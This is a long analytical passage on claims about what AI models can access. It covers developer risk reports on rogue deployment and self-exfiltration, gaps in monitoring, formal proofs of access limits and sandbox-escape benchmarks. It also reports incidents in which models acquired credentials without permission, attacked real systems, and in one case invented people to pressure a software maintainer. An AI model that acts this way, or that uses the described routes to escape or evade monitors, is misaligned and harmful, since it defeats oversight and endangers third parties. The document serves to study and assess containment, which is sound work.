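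Anthropic rates three protections against rogue deployment as weak: monitoring, the chance that staff would notice missing computing power, and the model's lack of inclination, since a copy with fewer restrictions could help it finish an ordinary task. The only protection rated moderate is that the model would probably not use such a copy for harm. Anthropic thinks it plausible that a model that wanted a rogue deployment "would sometimes fail", which is a much weaker claim than saying it cannot succeed.

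Both arguments depend on the model's propensity, the limited consequences of success, and the chance of catching the model, and depend little on restricted access. Anthropic bases the last of the three partly on a calculation. It argues that a model that attacked at all would probably attack more than once, giving monitors several chances to catch it. Suppose that a model has *n* good opportunities and attacks at each one independently with probability *p*. The probability that it attacks exactly once is highest when *p* = 1/*n*, where it is about 37% for large *n*. Anthropic points out that this leaves a probability of about 63% that the model either never attacks or attacks at least twice.

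But much of that 63% comes from cases where the model never attacks. If it attacks at least once, the probability that it attacks again is only about 42% at the same value of *p*, and lower if it attacks more rarely. The calculation puts an upper limit on the chance of exactly one attack, but it does not show that a model that attacks once will probably attack again. Anthropic acknowledges that even one successful launch of a rogue deployment could have serious consequences.

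The monitors also had known gaps. A staff member at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to get past them. The best strategy escaped detection nearly every time. Anthropic answers that Mythos Preview does not know about the weaknesses and is bad at guessing them. That may well be true, but the claim would need to be reassessed if the model learned how the monitoring works.

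### How the wording changed

The first report in the series, a pilot published in October 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), mainly covers the risk of sabotage in early summer 2025. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own inside an organisation. Anthropic rated the risk as very low but not quite negligible. The pilot also relied on a claim about access outside Anthropic, that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale in a way that might give it greater opportunities for sabotage. Customers could make that claim false by changing how they use Claude, even if Anthropic changed nothing.

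Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, rated the risk "very low but not negligible". One of its four main claims was that, with safeguards in place, the model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans made ambitious harmful actions "very difficult". This claim depends on both the model's limits and the safeguards, so a more capable model or a weaker safeguard could make it false. By April, Anthropic had given up much of the part about the model's limits.

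The February report also predicted what permissions people would grant. Anthropic did not expect to give Opus 4.6 "higher security permissions than a single insider" unless it added more safeguards, according to the passage quoted in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR mostly agreed, but objected that Claude probably has far more places to find exploits or raise its privileges than any single employee.

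The objection is a good one because an employee works on a few projects at a time, while thousands of copies of a model may be at work across the company. Even if each copy had an ordinary employee's permissions, together they could come across many more misplaced credentials and misconfigured services than one employee would. METR called the issue minor and dropped it after Anthropic revised the report in early March.

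The credential-seeking that drew attention in Mythos Preview had already appeared in Opus 4.6, the model before it. NDTV quoted Anthropic's description of Opus 4.6's "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in internal use. METR learned further details in private correspondence, including that the tendency to acquire API keys had no clear source.

METR nevertheless agreed that self-exfiltration and rogue deployment contributed little catastrophic risk, and it found no significant problems with Anthropic's reasoning about them. Its main disagreement was that Anthropic's tests for harmful goals might miss problems, partly because the model might recognise that it was being tested. Its other major objection was that it saw little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five of them first gave answers suggesting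 that the model could already replace a junior researcher, or soon could, but changed their answers after follow-up questions. METR also wrote that it was more confident in its overall agreement because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which it presented as evidence of what the model had not done.

Also in February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) extended the assessment from one model to all of the company's activities. With this wider scope, the assessment could be wrong if it missed one of those activities. The Next Web reported that Anthropic later acknowledged the report had not considered its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors test and rate models. Filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run there for eleven months. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low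 to low. The sample safety claims discussed earlier could also be wrong if their lists leave out a service.

In a second failure on those platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models they had not been granted access to, outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which they used for about two weeks. Anthropic found out from an outside tip.

The April update rated the risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developer's intentions, as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and the August report raised it to "low". According to The Next Web, Anthropic attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". These included three cases, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access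 to real computer systems. Anthropic added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it raised the rating because of uncertainty.

These ratings estimate the risk of catastrophic harm, not how much a model can access. A model can therefore reach many things nobody intended it to and still receive a rating of "very low". This is roughly what happened in April, when Anthropic gave that rating after a few dozen significant incidents in internal use.

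The August arguments about self-exfiltration and rogue deployment relied heavily on detection. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) summarises them as the claim that Anthropic would catch both and limit the damage. He was unconvinced, partly because Anthropic had failed to notice unintended internet access in its own evaluations until events at OpenAI prompted a review. His contents list also includes a part of the report about an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. His objection is fair, because a claim that monitors would catch something has to account for cases where monitors failed or were absent.

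### The sentences compared

The table sorts statements from these documents by the five readings of an access claim.

| Statement | Where | Reading | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 "won't be given higher security permissions than a single insider" | February report, quoted by METR | Nobody will grant access | Anthropic's expectation |
| Mythos Preview "does not have permission to manage access controls" | Anthropic, risk update | Nobody granted access | The statement itself |
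| Sandboxes "are not supposed to be granted generic cluster access" | Anthropic, risk update | Nobody meant to grant access | Design, with admitted mistakes |
| The sandbox was "separate from the system that was running the model itself" | Anthropic, system card | No connection exists, apart from the intended one | A description of the design |
| "nor did it demonstrate an ability to reach any internal systems" | Anthropic, system card | Nobody has seen it | One test with a different goal |
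| "we have not seen it show the same kinds of severe misbehavior" | Anthropic, system card | Nobody has seen it | Staff reports, monitoring and simulated tests |
| "it failed to find any novel exploits in a properly configured sandbox" | Anthropic, system card | It tried and failed | External testing of an early version |
| "not capable enough to execute on them to gain access to sensitive resources" | Anthropic, risk update | It could not obtain access | Anthropic's belief, with some details redacted |

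Only the last statement is a claim that the model could not obtain access. It concerns "a few other threat models" for escaping from sandboxes. The public version does not describe these, so outside readers cannot tell from it which routes Anthropic considered or how far the model was from succeeding. The other statements are narrower, and Anthropic mostly words them that way. A careless reader could still take several of them to mean "cannot", especially the footnote about internal systems.

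Google DeepMind's 2025 argument about scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro fits none of the five readings, because it is about the model's stealth and situational awareness and leaves open what the model can reach. Of the claims discussed here, it is most similar to Anthropic's February claim about secret reasoning and long plans. Both could still be true if a model had found a credential nobody gave it, as long as the model lacked the skill to use it unnoticed.

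### Why developers hedge and redact

Some of the hedging reflects what Anthropic knows. "Somewhat unlikely to succeed" is an honest assessment when nobody has tested the defences against the model in question, and replacing it with "cannot" would make the report worse.

In the risk update, Anthropic says it redacted text that could increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Most of the individual redaction notes cite intellectual property. Anthropic also withheld details of how its monitoring could fail, so that they would not appear in future search results or training data. It acknowledges that its monitoring relies to a significant extent on "security by obscurity". A model that had read a list of the gaps would be more dangerous, so publishing the evidence for a claim about containment could make the claim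 false.

The public cannot check the most important claims, but outside reviewers can reduce this problem. METR read Anthropic's February report in full and examined its five redactions. METR thought that disclosing the redacted passages would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although part of one passage could have been disclosed with little downside. METR also thought that the one redaction Anthropic had attributed to public safety should have been attributed to operational security as well. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could block publication of its review. METR wants that power limited to redactions in future.

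According to The Next Web, Anthropic had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report for excessive omissions or redactions, and gave it access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. One criticism in the model's review was that Anthropic had entirely removed one of the incidents most informative about alignment, when it could have included a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A review by the developer's own model is no substitute for an independent one, but the suggestion was sensible, because Anthropic could describe what a model reached, and whether anyone had granted that access, without explaining how the model reached it.

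Members of the US Congress have asked Anthropic for something similar. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) lists which internal systems a compromised model could reach among the questions it describes as not fully answered. This is a question about acquirable access, and a complete answer would also be useful to an attacker, so Anthropic has a reason not to publish all of it. Anthropic could still name the kinds of system within reach, give the date and assumptions of the assessment, and let an outside reviewer check the rest.

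## What formal proofs about access can establish

Records of past attempts can never fully support a claim that an agent cannot reach something. A formal proof comes closer, because it covers every sequence of steps that a set of rules allows. But the rules are part of a mathematical description of the system, which may leave something out. Computer scientists worked out the method and many of its limits in the 1970s, when they were concerned with people sharing a computer rather than with AI agents.

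### The access matrix and the safety problem

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described a computer's permissions with an access matrix. This is a table with a row for each subject (something active, such as a running program) and a column for each object (anything a subject can have rights over, including other subjects). In one of their examples, a program called Sam creates two files and lets another program, Joe, execute one and read the other:

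| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

The matrix shows current access. Harrison and colleagues added commands to describe how access changes. A command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations, such as entering a right or creating a new object. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give another program the right to read it.

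The safety problem is whether access can be acquired, specifically whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can put a given right into a cell that did not contain it. If none can, the matrix is "safe" for that right.

Owners can always give rights away, so most useful systems fail this test. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before applying the test. For an AI agent, a developer might delete the administrator from the matrix, because the administrator could connect the agent to the internet. A result of "safe" would then hold only if the agent could not trick the administrator into connecting it.

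Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve it for every system. Their proof uses access rights to simulate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject represents one square of the tape and owns the subject that represents the next. A subject's right over itself represents the symbol on its square, and another right marks the machine's position and state. The commands move this marker and create a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. A particular right appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that solved the safety problem for every system could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

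### Systems that people can analyse

This result rules out a single method for analysing all systems, but some systems can still be analysed. Harrison and colleagues draw a comparison with grammars. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet people can still prove that the grammar of a particular programming language is unambiguous. Miller and Shapiro complain that readers often take the 1976 paper to mean that nobody can ever calculate a limit on future permissions. They themselves read it as showing that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules that make the calculation impossible.

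The question is decidable for real computers because their memory is finite, but an exact answer could take too long to be useful. Harrison and colleagues showed that even without commands that create anything, the general problem belongs to a class of problems that probably require exponential time.

It helps more to restrict the commands. Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for "mono-operational" systems, in which each command performs a single operation. Commands can check that a right is present but not that it is absent, so deleting things never helps an attacker. A single operation also cannot both create something and give it rights, so an attacker gains nothing by creating more than one subject. The shortest route to a forbidden right therefore has a maximum length. With *g* kinds of right, |S₀| subjects and |O₀| objects at the start, it is at most

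*g*(|S₀| + 1)(|O₀| + 1) + 1 steps.

With 5 kinds of right, 10 subjects and 20 objects, the limit is 1,156 steps, and a program can search for every route up to that length. But few real systems are this simple, since even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations.

Later researchers looked for the boundary between the two cases. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, reports that with all deletion forbidden, the problem is still undecidable if each command checks at most two conditions, but decidable if each checks only one. Whether a "cannot" claim can be proved therefore depends heavily on the design of the rules, which the developer often chooses.

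### The take-grant model

The take-grant model fixes the rules in advance. According to Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, researchers developed it in response to the 1976 result. It represents a system as a graph in which points stand for subjects and objects, and arrows show who has which rights over what. Two rights are special: take (*t*) and grant (*g*). Only subjects can act, and they have four rules:

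- **Take.** If *x* has *t* over *y*, and *y* has a right over *z*, then *x* can acquire that right over *z*.
- **Grant.** If *x* has *g* over *y*, and *x* has a right over *z*, then *x* can give that right to *y*.
- **Create.** *x* can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove.** *x* can give up any of its rights.

Rights can move against the direction of an arrow. Suppose Ann has *t* over Bob, so she can take his rights but he cannot directly take hers. If Bob creates a folder over which he has *t* and *g*, Ann can take *g* over the folder from him. She can then grant one of her own rights to the folder, and Bob can take it from there. Between subjects that cooperate, the direction of a take or grant arrow therefore does not affect which rights can pass from one to the other.

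The predicate can•share(*α*, *x*, *y*, G₀) is true if *x* can eventually obtain a right *α* over *y* from a starting graph G₀. According to Bishop, this is the case exactly when *x* already has the right, or when some *s* has it and a suitable chain of take and grant arrows connects *x* to *s*. The chain runs through "islands", which are groups of subjects joined directly by such arrows, and "bridges", which connect islands through passive objects. Only certain patterns of arrows make a bridge, because objects cannot pass rights on themselves.

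A computer can check these conditions in time that grows linearly with the size of the graph, even though the create rule allows an unlimited number of new subjects and objects.

### The package service as a graph

A take-grant graph can represent the package service described earlier. The agent, the service and the administrator are subjects, and the internet is an object. Two ordinary rights, read (*r*) and write (*w*), cover receiving and sending data. Requesting a package counts as writing to the service, and downloading it counts as reading from the service.

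| From | To | Rights | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Service | *r*, *w* | The agent may request and receive packages. |
| Service | Internet | *r*, *w* | The service may fetch packages it lacks. |
| Administrator | Service | *t* | The administrator may use the service's connection for anything. |

No take or grant arrow connects to the agent, so it cannot take any rights and nobody can grant it any. It starts with rights over the service alone and can gain rights only over things it creates. Under these rules, it can never obtain the right to write to the internet, however long it runs and whatever the others do.

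Now suppose that someone left the administrator's password in a folder the agent can read. Anyone with the password can act as the administrator, so the folder has *t* over the administrator, and the agent has *t* over the folder. The agent can then apply the take rule three times:

| Step | The agent takes from | The agent gains | Things it has rights over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | Service, folder |
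| 1 | Folder | *t* over the administrator | Service, folder, administrator |
| 2 | Administrator | *t* over the service | The same three |
| 3 | Service | *r* and *w* over the internet | Service, folder, administrator, internet |

A correct inventory of the agent's starting rights would list the service and the folder but not the internet. The internet is in the final set, so "does not have access" is true at the start, but "cannot get access" is false. The second step doesn't let the agent reach anything new, but the third step depends on it. A developer who tracked only which systems an agent could reach, and not its rights over them, would miss the second step.

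The agent in this example needs no help, but in other cases several subjects must act before a right can move. Snyder also worked out how to find the smallest number that must act. Suppose only a second agent can read the folder, and it can put rights into a shared workspace from which the first agent can take them. The second agent can then take control of the administrator account and grant that control to the workspace. Because both agents must act, a test of the first agent alone would not reveal this route.

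### Information without permission

The first graph, without the password, shows that the agent can never get permission to use the internet, but it may still be able to send information there. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) extends the take-grant model to cover information that reaches someone who has no permission to read its source, as when Alice sends Bob copies of a file he can't open himself.

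They add four rules for such flows. Under one of them, if *a* can write to *b* and *b* can write to *c*, information can pass from *a* to *c*, as long as *a* and *b* are subjects. In the first graph, the agent can write to the service and the service can write to the internet, so information can pass from the agent to the internet. This is the small authority over the internet that package requests give the agent. The agent chooses the package name, and the service sends that name out if the package is missing.

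These rules show potential flows. What the service does with a request determines whether information passes, and how much. If the service only forwards names from a fixed list, the agent can send very little.

This is why the difference between permission and authority matters for proofs. Miller and Shapiro argue that three decades of formal work had considered only the arrangement of permissions, which amounts to treating every program as hostile. This cautious assumption led researchers to declare some security policies impossible when a simple, trustworthy program could enforce them. Miller and Shapiro would also consider how selected programs behave, which gives a tighter limit on authority. For the package service, this would mean proving that it forwards only approved names. The proof would then depend on the service's code as well as the arrangement of permissions.

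A trustworthy program can still do harm if it uses its own authority to carry out someone else's request. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a lightly altered true story from a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which the user had no permission to change, and the compiler overwrote it because the file was in the folder the compiler could write to.

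According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which it was using for each file. The code was correct when it was written but became wrong when someone gave the compiler permission to write to the folder. Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, each of which identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would then have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not give it one for the billing file.

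The package service is a deputy too, because it acts on the agent's requests with its own internet connection. If the agent could influence where the service connects, the agent could use that connection without gaining any permission.

### Proofs about a real kernel

The graphs above are models, and someone still has to show that real software follows the rules. The best-known attempt concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is a small program at the core of an operating system that controls how other programs use memory and communicate. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proves that seL4 enforces two properties. Integrity means that a program can change only what a stated policy lets it change. Authority confinement means that a program's rights cannot grow beyond the policy.

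The policy is a graph of the system's parts and their rights over each other. Sewell and colleagues showed that if the actual rights fit inside the policy before a program calls the kernel, they still fit after the call. The rights therefore still fit after any sequence of calls. In the notation used earlier, every set in the series A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on stays within a limit that the developer can inspect in advance, which is the kind of result a "cannot" claim needs.

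The proof applies to the kernel's C code as well as to a simplified model of it, and a computer checked each step. It took about ten person-months. It builds on an earlier proof that the code does what its specification requires, which took about 25 person-years. Translating a real system into a simple graph can be harder than analysing the graph. Sewell and colleagues had also tried twice to show that seL4 follows the take-grant rules directly, and both attempts ran into difficulties because one call to the kernel combines several take-grant steps.

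Some programs have to be left out of the theorem. Sewell and colleagues use the example of a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks at a time without letting information pass between them. A full copy of Linux routes the traffic, but nobody has to trust it because the kernel keeps it within the policy. A small program called the router manager, however, can reach both networks and has enough authority to break the policy, so engineers have to verify its behaviour separately.

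If an agent took the place of the untrusted Linux system, the package service would be in much the same position as the router manager. The kernel could stop the agent from opening its own internet connection, but it would not stop the service from using one that the policy allows, even when the service is acting on the agent's request.

Two years later, in *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues extended the work to secrets, proving limits on what programs can read or infer. They assumed that all programs running after the initial setup are malicious, know the kernel's code and work together. This assumption suits a group of capable agents, and no set of tests could cover everything they might do.

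Murray and colleagues also list what they did not prove. They assume that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and some low-level code are correct. Programs might still signal to each other through timing, and the proof applies only if devices are barred from accessing memory directly. The guarantee begins only after a first program with complete authority has set up the system correctly and destroyed itself. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that a verified kernel does not make the whole system verified, because the system's design and initial setup also matter.

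### Proofs about the software around a model

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies a similar approach to agentic frameworks, the software that turns a model's output into actions. A framework accepts only certain types of action, so the paper treats the model as a procedure that might return any action of those types. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the model's intelligence or intentions.

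Suppose that the framework is in state *s*, the model requests action *a*, and the framework produces an outside effect *e* and moves to state *s′*. A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) determines whether this step is acceptable. Moon and Varshney first prove that a simplified model of the framework obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. They then prove that each step of a more detailed model matches a step of the simplified one. It follows that

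Π(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) holds at every step *i*, for every sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, …

Dafny, a proof-checking program, has been used to check PocketFlow, a very small framework. It confirmed that the framework allows an agent to read files only from its workspace, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny then produced the Python code that runs.

The guarantee depends on "effect exclusivity", the assumption that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified layer. Moon and Varshney state that the guarantee does not cover effects that bypass this layer, for example through direct network access or a fault in the operating system. They also warn that if one permitted action lets the agent run arbitrary commands, the guarantee is only as strong as the controls on that action. This is a serious limitation for coding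 agents, which often need to run commands. The proof is most useful for agents with a few narrow actions.

Moon and Varshney identify three ways a verified system could fail. The proof might fail, which Dafny would detect. An effect might bypass the verified layer. Or the policy might not express what its writers intended. The third failure happened in their own experiments, in which AI models wrote the formal specifications. One test agent retrieved documents, but the policy template had no place to record them. When the AI model writing the specification could see the agent's code, it left the template's list of tool calls empty. The rule "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no tool calls to check, and the documents went unchecked. The specification passed all three of their quality checks and the final proof.

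The workspace rule could have a similar gap. The formal statement requires the text of a file's path to start with the name of the workspace. But a folder can contain a link to a file elsewhere, so the text of a path does not always show where the file is. Something else would have to rule out such links.

The framework sits above the sandbox, the operating system's kernel and the hardware, which Moon and Varshney describe as audited rather than verified. They illustrate the risk with Copy Fail, a privilege-escalation flaw that had been in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026. They recommend a sandbox as well, to limit the damage if something bypasses the verified layer. This is sensible, but the two protections are not independent for an agent that is allowed to run commands. The verified layer would let it run code, and the sandbox would then depend on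 a kernel that might have another such flaw.

### A flaw is a missing rule

A software flaw can make a correct proof irrelevant. Take the first package-service graph again, with no password in reach. Suppose that the service's login check has a flaw that lets any user act as the administrator. In the graph, this adds a fifth rule:

**Flaw.** If *x* has *w* over the service, then *x* can acquire *t* over the service.

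The agent has *w* over the service, so it can acquire *t*, and then take *r* and *w* over the internet. The starting graph is the same as before, but the answer has changed from "never" to "in two steps". The original calculation was correct for the four rules it covered, but the real system had five.

Bishop calls a model "safe" if no allowed sequence of steps leads to the forbidden transfer. He calls a real system "secure" only if its model is safe and the system correctly implements that model. He adds that analyses of safety are far more common than proofs of security, because correct implementation is hard to prove. seL4 is an exception, but its proof covers only the kernel. Unmodelled flaws mattered in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

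A formal model can have the right rules but the wrong starting graph. For example, the graph may lack an arrow for a password left in an old log. Passwords are also only data, and Miller and Shapiro point out that access to data depends on knowledge rather than permission, so anyone who can work out your private key has it. An agent that guessed the administrator's password would gain the administrator's rights without following any arrow.

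### Assumptions that people can check

Defenders of formal proof reply that every other kind of evidence also depends on assumptions, and that a proof at least makes them explicit. Murray and colleagues argue that people who evaluate a system built on seL4 can focus on checking the proof's assumptions, which is much simpler than establishing the system's security from scratch.

Some assumptions behind formal proofs are much easier to check than others. Engineers can inspect the running environment to find out whether a device has direct access to memory or whether a service has gained a new connection. But nobody can confirm by inspection that a processor or the whole of Linux has no exploitable flaw. Developers can, however, depend on less unverified code. Murray and colleagues verified 8,830 lines of C, while Sewell and colleagues describe a Linux system as having millions of lines.

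The proof itself can also be wrong. Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper by Harrison and colleagues. One was in an argument about mono-operational systems, for which they supplied a corrected proof, and neither was in the undecidability proof. Computer checking makes such mistakes much less likely, although it did not detect the empty list in Moon and Varshney's experiment, because the proof about that list was valid.

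For the package service, the first graph supports this claim: "Starting from these rights, and under the take-grant rules, no sequence of actions gives the agent permission to write to the internet." The graph does not support "the agent cannot send data to the internet", because the service passes on package names, which can carry data. It supports "the agent cannot get internet access" only if the developer also has evidence that the graph is complete, that the agent cannot guess the password, and that the service's software follows the rules.

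## What controlled tests of escape and restraint show

Unlike a formal model, a test uses the real software, including any flaws in it, but it covers only the attempts that take place. A capability test of an AI agent measures whether it can get out of its sandbox when told to, while a propensity test measures whether it oversteps its limits without being told to, while doing some other task. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs both. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from UK AISI, describes tests of whether models will misbehave as "still nascent".

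### A benchmark for escaping from containers

Developers often use containers as sandboxes. A container separates a program's files and processes from the rest of the computer but shares the computer's kernel, so a careless setting or a kernel flaw can let the program out. In March 2026, UK AISI and a co-author at the University of Oxford published SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks that test whether an agent can escape. Each container runs inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer with its own kernel, and the agent must read a line of text stored in the virtual machine but outside the container (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, 2026). The virtual machine still confines an agent that gets out of the container.

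The researchers planted a known weakness in each task, either a careless setting or a publicly documented flaw in container software or the kernel. The agent is told that it has to escape from a container, but not what the weakness is. The researchers rated the tasks for difficulty from 1 to 5, based on how long a security professional would need, from under ten minutes to two hours. They also confirmed that every task was solvable by running a reference solution.

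Nine models first tried each task five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. The leading models almost always escaped at levels 1 and 2, which mostly involve configuration mistakes that real developers make. At level 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of attempts. No model solved a task at level 4 or 5. Overall, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their attempts, compared with 18% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Many attempts cost about $1.

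These results were out of date within two months. By then the researchers had tested newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens, 40 times the earlier limit, and Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once. It failed in 14 of its 90 attempts, and in all 14 it had crashed its own sandbox. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed in about a third of their attempts. The higher limit may account for some of the improvement. UK AISI had written in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* that none of the models solved the hardest tasks. That was true of the original nine, but a developer who had relied on it as evidence that a sandbox was secure would soon have needed new evidence.

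Each escape shows that an agent can get out of a container with that weakness. The researchers had put the weakness there, so the escape does not show that the agent could get out of a well-maintained container. In the external tests described earlier, an early version of Mythos Preview found no new exploits in a correctly configured sandbox.

Even the researchers, who were specialists building a test of escape, had not listed every way out. While they were developing the benchmark, models found four that nobody had planned. Two relied on default login details in the virtual machine, and two on kernel flaws other than the planted ones. The researchers closed all four.

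Marchand and colleagues warn against treating the scores as the likelihood that an agent would break into a defended system. Nobody was monitoring the agents, and the researchers had planted the weaknesses. The benchmark also leaves out attacks on the virtual machine, attempts to persuade people, and flaws in particular applications. The package service described earlier is one such application, so a model that failed all 18 tasks might still escape through it. The scores may understate what models can do, because the researchers used a simple agent without web search or lasting memory.

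### Why an agent might fail a test

An agent can fail an escape test even if it is able to pass. Testers call this under-elicitation, meaning the test did not draw out the model's best performance. SandboxEscapeBench gives examples of several causes.

Some models refused or gave up. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of its attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. It used refusal language in about 46% of its attempts, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before reaching the token limit. Opus 4.5 never stopped early. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills, but its score may also reflect unwillingness.

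Other attempts failed because the model did not find the weakness. When the researchers told Opus 4.5 what the weakness was, its success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled. In a real system, an agent might get the same help from a note that another agent left.

The average success rate also rose roughly with the logarithm of the token limit, so each tenfold increase added a similar amount. This trend held across many tasks, but an agent's chances of exploiting a single weakness may jump suddenly at a higher limit. Marchand and colleagues therefore caution that an absence of successes at one limit does not rule out a weakness.

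### How much a series of failures proves

Even if an agent tries as hard as it can, a few failures prove little. Suppose that each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. The probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the highest success rate consistent with *n* failures is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

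| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The original models typically had five attempts at each of the hardest tasks. Five failures on a task are consistent with a success rate as high as 45%.

The number of tests a developer needs also depends on how many attempts agents will make in real use. If *n* test attempts all fail, then at the highest plausible success rate there is still a 95% chance of at least one escape in the next *n* attempts. To be confident that the chance of any escape in *N* real attempts is below 1%, the developer would need about 300*N* test attempts, all of which fail. For a thousand real attempts, that is about 300,000 tests.

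The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and that conditions stay the same. If an agent repeats the same unsuccessful approach a thousand times, the thousandth failure adds almost no evidence. If agents can leave notes for each other, later attempts may be much more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

Few developers could run so many tests, but they can also reduce *N*. An agent with a lower propensity to try to escape will make fewer attempts in the same number of runs, which is one reason to measure propensity.

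### Agents that already had internet access

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, contains useful evidence about propensity, although UK AISI ran the exercise to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents practise attacks. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the models live internet access so that they could download tools, and disabled the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

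Agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs (8%), but the rate varied widely between models. UK AISI counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

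The agents misused access they already had, an internet connection that UK AISI had deliberately given them. UK AISI found no attempt to escape the sandbox or attack its own systems. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* correctly reported that the agents did not break out of their sandboxes, whereas *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) described them as "breaking out of safety tests". The lack of escape attempts is only weak evidence that the agents would stay in a sealed sandbox, because an agent that is already online has less reason to break out.

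The 10 runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible unless the agent went beyond the task's intended scope. UK AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way. It says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

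### Simulated versions of the incidents

To find out how common this behaviour was, researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic recreated parts of such incidents in simulations, where an agent's actions could not harm anyone. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 scenarios. Each scenario included a cybersecurity task with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The paper measured how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

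Anthropic built its simulations after finding that its own models had attacked real systems during tests. One was a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Anthropic measured how often a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into someone else's system. Another simulation used ordinary programming tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking the sandbox boundary. Four models appear in all three sets of results:

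| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to leave the sandbox (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |

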